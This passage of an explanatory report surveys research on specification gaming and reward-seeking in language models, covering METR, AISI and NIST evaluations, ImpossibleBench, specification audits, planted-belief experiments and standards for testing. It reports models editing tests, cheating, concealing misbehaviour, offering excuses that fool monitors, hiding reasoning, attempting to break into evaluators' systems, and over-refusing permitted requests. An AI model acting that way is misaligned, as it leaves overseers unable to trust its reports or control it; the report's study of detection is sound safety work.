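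Two small projects have since repeated parts of this work. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 gamed by far the most, often after being told not to. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* found that o3 gamed a task about speeding up training in all ten runs, as judged by another language model. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they make it very unlikely that METR's result was a quirk of its own set-up.

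### Results from 2026

By June 2026, gaming had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those runs:

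| Treatment of gamed runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a run as a failure because the model took a shortcut may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the work. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such runs out removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR didn't regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement.

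The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble with its own hacking exercises, whose rules limit which systems a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating, including failed attempts, as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance if the other samples were of similar size.

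Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, five of which involve no code. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quarterly quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In another, an email assistant has to decide whether its user should see a message recommending a rival assistant. Every leading model they tested gamed its objective at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least.

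The most useful experiment compared four pairs of openly available models, where developers had made the second model in each pair from the first by using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In every pair, the second model gamed its objective more often, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% would take a model from 10% to 27%. Averaged across models, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the fact that all the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

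### Newer models

Rates of gaming have not moved in one direction between model generations, though Anthropic's have mostly fallen. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible computer-use tasks, the rate fell from 24.0% to 13.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model's rate of successful cheating during training was at or near the lowest of any recent model. The model was also much less likely than Claude Opus 5 to use leaked answers without telling the user, but about as likely as earlier models.

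OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating, but on AISI's tests it was no worse than GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and thinks cheating depends a good deal on how each developer trains its models.

Rankings also change with the test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed ImpossibleBench more than the newer Claude models, but in the 2026 suite it was one of the two models that gamed least. A developer could therefore choose a test that makes its model look good without misreporting anything. Comparisons between model generations are only informative when both models are given the same tasks with the same wording.

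### How much instructions help

Changing a few sentences in the prompt can matter more than changing the model.

| Model and test | Change | Rate before | Rate after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, conflicting short problems | Told to stop and report flawed tests | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3, conflicting short problems | Same | Over 85% | 33% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5, conflicting repairs | Stricter wording | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
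| Claude Opus 4.1, conflicting repairs | Stricter wording | 55% | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5, conflicting repairs | Given a way to abandon the task | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3, conflicting repairs | Given a way to abandon the task | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding | Told not to game | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding | Told not to game | 45.0% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
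| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer tasks | Told not to game | 13.3% | 3.8% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer tasks | Told not to game | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |

Some of what researchers call gaming may be a reasonable reading of a bad instruction. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench told models to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. No model could do both, so a model that chose to pass the tests was still following one of its instructions. In that case the fault is largely in the objective as written, and the right fix is to rewrite the prompt.

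Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because every version of the ImpossibleBench prompt prohibited editing the tests, in capital letters, and several models edited them anyway. A large effect from a prompt also doesn't show that the model had misunderstood before, just as drivers slow down at a speed camera sign although most of them already knew the limit.

The option to abandon the task is especially informative because it gives the model an acceptable way to fail without adding information about what the user wants. The large drop in gaming for GPT-5 and o3 suggests that these models had learned to deliver a passing result whenever the alternative was delivering nothing. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning became less biased after Anthropic restored training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. But the option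 made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried something similar and found that it greatly reduced gaming in models from OpenAI and xAI, while in the others gaming stayed the same or became slightly more common.

Forbidding the exact shortcut by name worked better in their tests. It almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting but helped less with coding. They point out that a real user would rarely know which shortcut to forbid. In the small RE-Bench replication, clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation cut o3's gaming from ten of ten runs to three.

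Outsiders usually can't investigate the cause much further because they don't see the training, but developers sometimes can. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some of its computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related gaming then appeared in other tasks that the company had kept out of training. Anthropic audited every task of that type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. In this case, a behavioural test led to a specific, correctable mistake in an objective. Testing whether a model has come to pursue reward for its own sake requires other methods.

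### False alarms

Ambiguous instructions can make a model appear to cheat when it hasn't. When NIST reviewed its prompts, it found that it had never prohibited models from looking up solutions to the hacking exercises. In the server test, it had not told them that they must use the specified flaw. It had also forbidden looking up any additional details, so a model that downloaded the program's source code would have broken the written rule, even though NIST considered this legitimate.

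NIST rewrote these rules, and its review tool then produced fewer false positives. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their settings may contain ambiguities too, but note that in most of them at least one model rarely games the objective. This is a fair defence because it shows that a model can find the intended reading, though it doesn't show that the other reading is unreasonable. ImpossibleBench has a related problem with faulty test alterations. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of the one-off repair tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the original solution, or submitting no solution at all, passed the altered tests. They couldn't run this check on the short problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

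False alarms matter most when gaming is rare. Suppose a model games 10 runs in 1,000, and a monitor catches 6 of them but also flags 2% of the other 990. The monitor will raise about 26 alarms, of which only about a quarter are correct. A developer who published the raw count would report more than double the true rate. NIST reduces this problem by giving its reviewing models the intended solution, combining the verdicts of several models, and having people check the results.

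### Gaming that graders miss

Missed cases of gaming are probably a larger source of error than false alarms. ImpossibleBench is a good test of monitors because every passing run is a known case of gaming. As monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on the short problems. On the software repairs, Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. If a monitor catches half the cases and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%.

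In some of the runs the monitor missed, the model gave a plausible explanation for what it did. One task was to stop a program from relying on outdated settings. Claude Opus 4.1 gave those settings priority, as the altered test required, and described this as keeping the program compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, and a human reviewer might have had the same difficulty.

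Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable test. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely thought the action was allowed, which complicates METR's 2025 conclusion that models know they are going against users' wishes.

Reading a model's chain of thought is less useful for detecting cheating than METR's early results suggested. METR had found that when a model needed written reasoning to exploit a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed that it had done so. But according to The Decoder, AISI found no written reasoning behind 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's cheating actions, and for 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the reasoning showed no sign of the cheating. Both results can be true, because many shortcuts are simple enough to take without reasoning through them first. A monitor that reads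 only the reasoning will tend to catch elaborate gaming but miss simple gaming.

### Shortcuts nobody planted

A test with a planted shortcut can only measure whether a model takes that shortcut. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose shortcuts that weak models could use, so that they could compare many models, and they acknowledge that this may miss more complex gaming by strong models. Their suite also leaves out long programming projects and computer-use tasks, where Anthropic found its model guessing login details.

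Some of the most serious cases have come from accidents. AISI once misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Someone designing a test for gaming would be unlikely to have included that route, and if only correct answers were counted, the run would have been scored as an ordinary failure.

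To find such cases, evaluators have to read what models did on ordinary tasks, which takes too long to do entirely by hand. NIST recommends starting with an "overzealous" reviewing model that flags, for example, every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People can then sort the clever answers from the illegitimate ones and refine the rules. Unlike with planted tests, the evaluator must decide afterwards what counted as cheating. NIST also wants evaluators to share their transcripts so that others can check those decisions. NIST learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run the software repairs without internet access, while its own models had it.

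### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but they treat this as a lower bound on recognition, since they could see only part of the reasoning and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of such unstated recognition when it examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.1. Even explicit mentions are hard to track. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic saw the model mention being evaluated more often than other recent models did, while a separate automated measure showed the reverse.

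Recognising a test could make a model game its objective more or less often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases it then misbehaved more, which suggests that recognising a test had been improving its behaviour. In the hacking exercises at Anthropic, by contrast, models that mistook real systems for a simulation continued attacks they might otherwise have stopped. A model that treats a test as harmless may game it more than it would a real task.

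A falling rate of detected cheating is difficult to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. The same difficulty arises, more mildly, with Claude Mythos 5.1, which has one of Anthropic's lowest rates of cheating in training but is also among the company's most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. METR argues that ruling out this kind of evasion requires deep access to the developer's internal systems,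 so ordinary tests before release cannot do it.

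## Comparing a model with its designers' written intent and looking for hidden objectives

Every test for gaming requires someone to decide what the task was meant to achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what they want from their models more generally in documents called behaviour specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec includes both firm limits, such as a ban on extremist content, and guidance on manner, such as being "rationally optimistic". Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it to train its Claude models. An assessor can compare a model's answers with these documents without seeing the reward function.

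Good answers do not show why the model gives them. A model that follows the document because it has learned what graders like may stop following it when it detects no sign of a grader. Researchers have therefore begun to test which objectives a model pursues as well as how it behaves, which is harder and requires much more access.

### From a document to a set of tests

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic audit of models against their own developers' specifications. It split three documents into 118 statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google's 2022 rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot. For each statement, a language model proposed situations that would test it, then wrote prompts that a user might send. For "Be rationally optimistic", one situation was a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule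 by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement.

The researchers repeated the search over several rounds and kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, chosen to bring out both good and bad answers. They checked a small random sample by hand. A judge model graded each answer by returning true or false, based on the statement and examples of following and breaking it.

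The main measure uses a deliberately low standard, which is that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own document when judged by the developer's own model. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

The researchers chose prompts that would produce some failures, so these scores don't measure success rates in ordinary use. They are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each had a different document to satisfy, and Google had not written the Sparrow rules for the Gemini models in the audit. A judge model might also score its own company's model too leniently, though averaging the verdicts of three companies' judges gave similar results. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the audit's findings about the wording of the documents have stayed more relevant than the scores.

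### When the wording is at fault

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users more, contrary to the company's specification. Ahmed and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals. The training objective pulled the model away from the behavior the company had specified, and a specification test should catch this kind of fault.

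Another low score in the audit came instead from the specification's wording. One statement in OpenAI's specification tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise, avoid being prescriptive and give only generic advice. Most models did badly on this statement. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that models had lost marks for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save someone's life. The judges had applied the text as written, even though any sensible designer would want models to give those instructions.

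Here the written requirement is itself mis-specified, before anyone has turned it into a reward. Developers increasingly use such requirements to produce training signals, so those signals can contain the same fault. If OpenAI had trained a model on those judges' verdicts, the training would have pushed the model towards telling a frightened caller that it wasn't medically qualified.

A second project, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), looked for faults in the documents themselves. The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. They drew random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.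 For each request, they also wrote versions that leaned towards one value or the other, to make the choice harder. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of them sufficiently different from one another.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the spread of scores measured how far the models disagreed. The reasoning is that models trained on a clear rule should give similar answers. If OpenAI's five models respond to the same request in very different ways, OpenAI's document probably doesn't settle how to answer it.

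The researchers then had three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) check the answers of OpenAI's five models against the company's specification. The researchers flagged any answer that a majority of the judges found non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | No model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
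| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The share of scenarios in which all five OpenAI models were flagged rose from 0.7% when disagreement among the models was low to 9.7% when it was high.

The right-hand column is the closest these results come to measuring how often the document conflicts with itself. Five very different answers should include at least one that is acceptable, unless the rules leave no acceptable answer. Chance doesn't explain the figures. In the bottom row, all five answers failed in 5.1% of scenarios, but if answers failed independently, at the rate implied by 17.9% of scenarios having no failures, that would happen in only about 0.2%. OpenAI's models also share a developer and much of their training, so they may share faults, and some of the 5.1% may reflect those faults rather than conflicts in the document. The figure is also weak evidence about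 everyday requests, because the researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict.

Reading individual cases is more informative. Zhang and colleagues found requests for information that was possibly risky but useful for legitimate research. Answering them broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions".

The cause is harder to identify in their vaccine example, where all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the specification, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and in a similar example about a tobacco company, they should write the business plan without moralising. They should also be factually accurate. Either the models were too cautious or OpenAI wrote a broader permission than it wanted, and only someone at OpenAI could say which.

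Models can also score well against a specification that is itself inadequate. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed them all because the specification didn't distinguish a helpful refusal from a useless one.

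When a model scores low on a statement, a person can try to write an answer that complies. If nobody can, the statement conflicts with another one. If somebody can but the designers dislike the result, as with the CPR disclaimer, the statement is badly worded. If the compliant answer is good, the problem is in the model or its training. This check takes a few minutes per statement, and a standard could reasonably require developers to do it before publishing a score.

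### How far the judges agree

The judge models disagreed often enough to affect the results. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers.

The judges agreed 72% of the time on average, but part of that agreement is luck. They flagged 40% of answers on average, and two judges who each flagged 40% at random would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here kappa is (72 − 52) / (100 − 52), or about 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate.

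Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the specification rather than carelessness. In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 judged the response acceptable because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. People would probably disagree in much the same way.

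The rule for combining judges' verdicts matters even more than the choice of judge. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, a majority vote flagged all five models 9.7% of the time, compared with 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to flag an answer. A company that reports that its model complies with its specification in 95% of tests tells its customers very little unless it also names the judges and the rule.

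### Right answers for the wrong reason

Specification tests rely on the assumption that a model which behaves well on the test prompts will behave well elsewhere. That assumption can fail, as it did with a medical classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. A language model could similarly learn to seek high scores from the grader, the automatic process that scores its output in training. As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what they intended.

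*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where a "belief" is information that the model acts on. They measured this dependence by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour also changed.

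Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models suspect a test. GPT-5.5 suspected one when it saw a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences, and it submitted the code the user would like. The researchers therefore gave the model the information by training it further on invented documents, such as style guides, staff meeting transcripts and training manuals. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described only what somebody preferred and never showed an AI system acting on it, because the model might have copied the example.

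In one version, one copy of the model learned from the documents that OpenAI's grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions and the second writes loops, the model is following the grader.

The experiment needs both parties because of a problem in an early attempt. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. If the documents included only the grader's preference, a model that wanted to please users could likewise assume that users shared it.

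Planting an objective also lets researchers check a method against a known answer. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. Marks and colleagues had done something similar in 2025, using invented documents to teach models what reward models supposedly prefer. The models then behaved in line with those preferences.

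### What happened to o3 during training

The study mainly tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor that it will be honest, then finds it can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One of two sets of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the opposite.

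| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Percentages can understate an effect near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move, so for coding style the researchers used log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model does something when the documents say that the grader favours it, and p₂ is how often it does so when they say that the grader opposes it. On this scale, the gap for broken promises is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. So the odds of a broken promise were about 2 times as high early in training, and about 68 times as high late in training, when the documents said that the grader favoured it as when they said that the grader opposed it.

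The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as after it learned that the grader rewards finishing. It was already acting as though finishing was what counted, and it became honest only when it learned that honesty would score better. If this holds more widely, training such a model to be honest may only teach it where graders check for honesty.

The trend also appeared in coding style, where no choice is right or wrong. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law used as a control as training went on. The gap barely changed when the documents set up conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. The strength of the trend varied a good deal from test to test. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the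 grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the versions in the experiment had no safety training. The documents also changed what the researchers wanted to measure. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing two copies removes much of this effect, since it occurs in both.

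The method also assumes that the model's own notion of "the grader" matches the one in the documents, and that the two sets of documents are equally persuasive. Højmark and colleagues matched the sets for length, tone and variety but couldn't rule out a difference they hadn't thought of. In some tests the models rarely recalled the planted facts, which would make them look less responsive to the grader than they are. The experiment also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

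I still think this is the best evidence so far that training can give a language model an objective its designers didn't choose. It differs from the evidence on gaming because the researchers changed only the model's information about the grader and saw the behaviour change in response.

### Why more varied training may not help

The usual remedy for a wrongly learned goal is more varied training, which worked for the shield-collecting agents in the monster game. However, more variety doesn't penalise reward-seeking, because working out what the grader will score highly and producing it earns reward in every situation.

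Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) expresses this kind of reasoning mathematically. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The co-authors come from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but the wider research agenda is Apollo's alone.

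Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 training attempts. If they all involve one type of task, a trick that works only on that task has 100,000 chances to earn reward. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 types, the trick has 1,000 chances, while the habit of guessing what the grader checks still has 100,000.

But the habit of doing what the user asked also has 100,000 chances to be rewarded. It is just as general, and it gets as much reward wherever the grader is right. Reward-seeking does better only on tasks where the grader rewards the wrong thing. The number of faulty graders would then matter more than variety, which is a reason to check every training task's objective and not only the most important ones. Anthropic did this kind of check when it audited the tasks that had rewarded Claude Mythos 5.1 for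 guessing login details. It is still unclear whether a realistic number of faulty graders is enough to make a model seek reward, and a framework that measures training pressures should be well suited to finding out.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal an objective that its answers and written reasoning don't. Højmark and colleagues collect some evidence of this kind from Anthropic's reports. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking account of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Researchers studied Claude Fable 5 with linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in internal activity. They found that the model represented easily exploited tasks differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training.

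A model can represent its grader without working to please it, just as students can know who marks their essays and still care about the subject. When the researchers suppressed Fable 5's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training. This result is stronger than detecting the representation, because the model must have been using the information at least some of the time.

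Anthropic needs these tools more than it did a year ago. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Assessors who rely on written reasoning will therefore miss more. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of explaining a network completely to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including catching misbehaviour the model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

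Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor could investigate further if these tools produce a worrying result, but shouldn't treat the absence of one as evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

### What an outside assessor could run

Anyone who can pay for access to a model can test it against a published specification. Ahmed and colleagues did this from a university and published their prompts, the models' responses and the judges' ratings. The main obstacle is that the developer must first publish a specification. Ahmed and colleagues found only three that qualified, and Zhang and colleagues, writing in October 2025, considered OpenAI's the only detailed one.

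The experiment with invented documents requires permission to train the model further. Outsiders can further train an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, but they could not have repeated the work on o3 without OpenAI's help, because the company has never released the intermediate versions. Those versions were needed to show that the tendency grew during training. Reading a model's internal activity requires its weights or a developer willing to run the analysis.

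Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is inadequate, and that external evaluators need the access an employee would have. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, which happened long before there was a final version to test. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it stands to benefit from the conclusion, but its experiment on o3 supports the point.

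In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement under which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. Among other things, they will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned and under control.

The non-profit lab Transluce has a shorter, six-week pilot. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from past training and testing, and some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests. They can also run some of their own tests. The published terms don't mention further training of a model or access to its internal activity, so Transluce would have to ask OpenAI's permission for either. OpenAI can also have non-public information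 removed from the report, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was reporting that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot too, perhaps so far that Apollo would be unable to tell whether the models can act against their users.

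## What a standard could require on the basis of these measurements

Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over access gives a sceptical drafter another reason to keep mis-specification out of a standard, because assessors can't measure it without enough access. The test results add to the case, because a model's rate of gaming varies greatly between tests and AI judges often disagree about whether an answer complies with a specification.

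This objection is strong against a test that a system must pass. ISO/IEC drafting rules list "verifiability" among their principles, which roughly means that a committee should include only requirements that somebody can check. Bicycle helmets are easy to check. A laboratory drops a helmet with a sensor inside onto an anvil, and the helmet passes if the deceleration stays below a limit set in the standard. People agree on what the test measures, a second laboratory would get nearly the same result, and anyone can buy a helmet to test. A conformity test for mis-specified objectives would need the same four things: an agreed definition of what it measures, repeatable results, a threshold and an assessor with access to the system.

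### Whether a test measures what it claims

A construct is something people can't observe directly, such as intelligence or a teacher's effectiveness, and have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity used to measure it.

One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is also a mis-specified objective. US health systems use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra help. The aim is to find those with the greatest care needs, but many of these systems predict care costs instead. Patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally ill patients who get it easily. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues of one such model, which found that only 18% of the patients selected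 were Black and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. An accuracy test would have missed this, since the model could have predicted costs very well.

Jacobs and Wallach separate reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results, from construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to. They describe an experienced New York teacher whom one model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. That measurement is unreliable, so there is little point in asking what it measures. Construct validity has seven aspects, and for a test of specification gaming they amount to these questions:

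- **Face validity:** do the results look plausible to someone who knows the systems?
- **Content validity:** do the tasks cover every important kind of gaming, and nothing else?
- **Convergent validity:** do systems that game this test also game other sound tests?
- **Discriminant validity:** is the score free of things it shouldn't measure, such as coding skill?
- **Predictive validity:** does the score predict anything outside the test, such as customers' complaints about work that only looked finished?
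- **Hypothesis validity:** does the score fit what researchers already have good reason to believe about gaming?
- **Consequential validity:** what happens once people start using the score?

Researchers don't agree on what gaming includes, so it is hard to establish that current tests have content validity. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) groups three behaviours under one heading: breaking legal or ethical limits to reach a performance target, carrying out harmful requests to satisfy the user, and exploiting the scoring. An agent that obeys a harmful request has done what the user wanted, so a standard that counted this as gaming would be testing for something other than gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can be perfectly repeatable and still leave out much of its subject. Tests with planted shortcuts may have this problem.

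Discriminant validity is doubtful because a low score may only reflect a lack of skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests checking whether several tests of the same ability share a signal that tests of other abilities lack. Nobody has yet shown such a signal for gaming, and models' rankings change from test to test.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that predicts reoffending from arrest records. Its scores would probably agree with those of other software built on arrests, and all of them would wrongly treat arrests as crimes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that act as judges. Three judges would agree perfectly but be wrong if they all marked a model down for explaining CPR.

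These weaknesses are common in AI testing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often had this problem. Only 53% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so an assessor certifying a test's validity would face some of the same difficulty.

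Jacobs and Wallach argue that construct validity is always a matter of degree and "not a yes/no box to be checked", whereas a certificate is either granted or withheld. A standards body can reduce this conflict by certifying a narrow claim, such as "this agent did not edit test files in these 300 tasks", and leaving readers to decide how much to infer from it.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an assessor gives a coding agent 300 tasks and finds no gaming. If the agent's true rate of gaming is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

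p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives almost the same answer.) But a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 gamed tasks in a million uses. To show that there would be no more than 100, the assessor would need about 30,000 clean runs, and to show no more than one, about three million.

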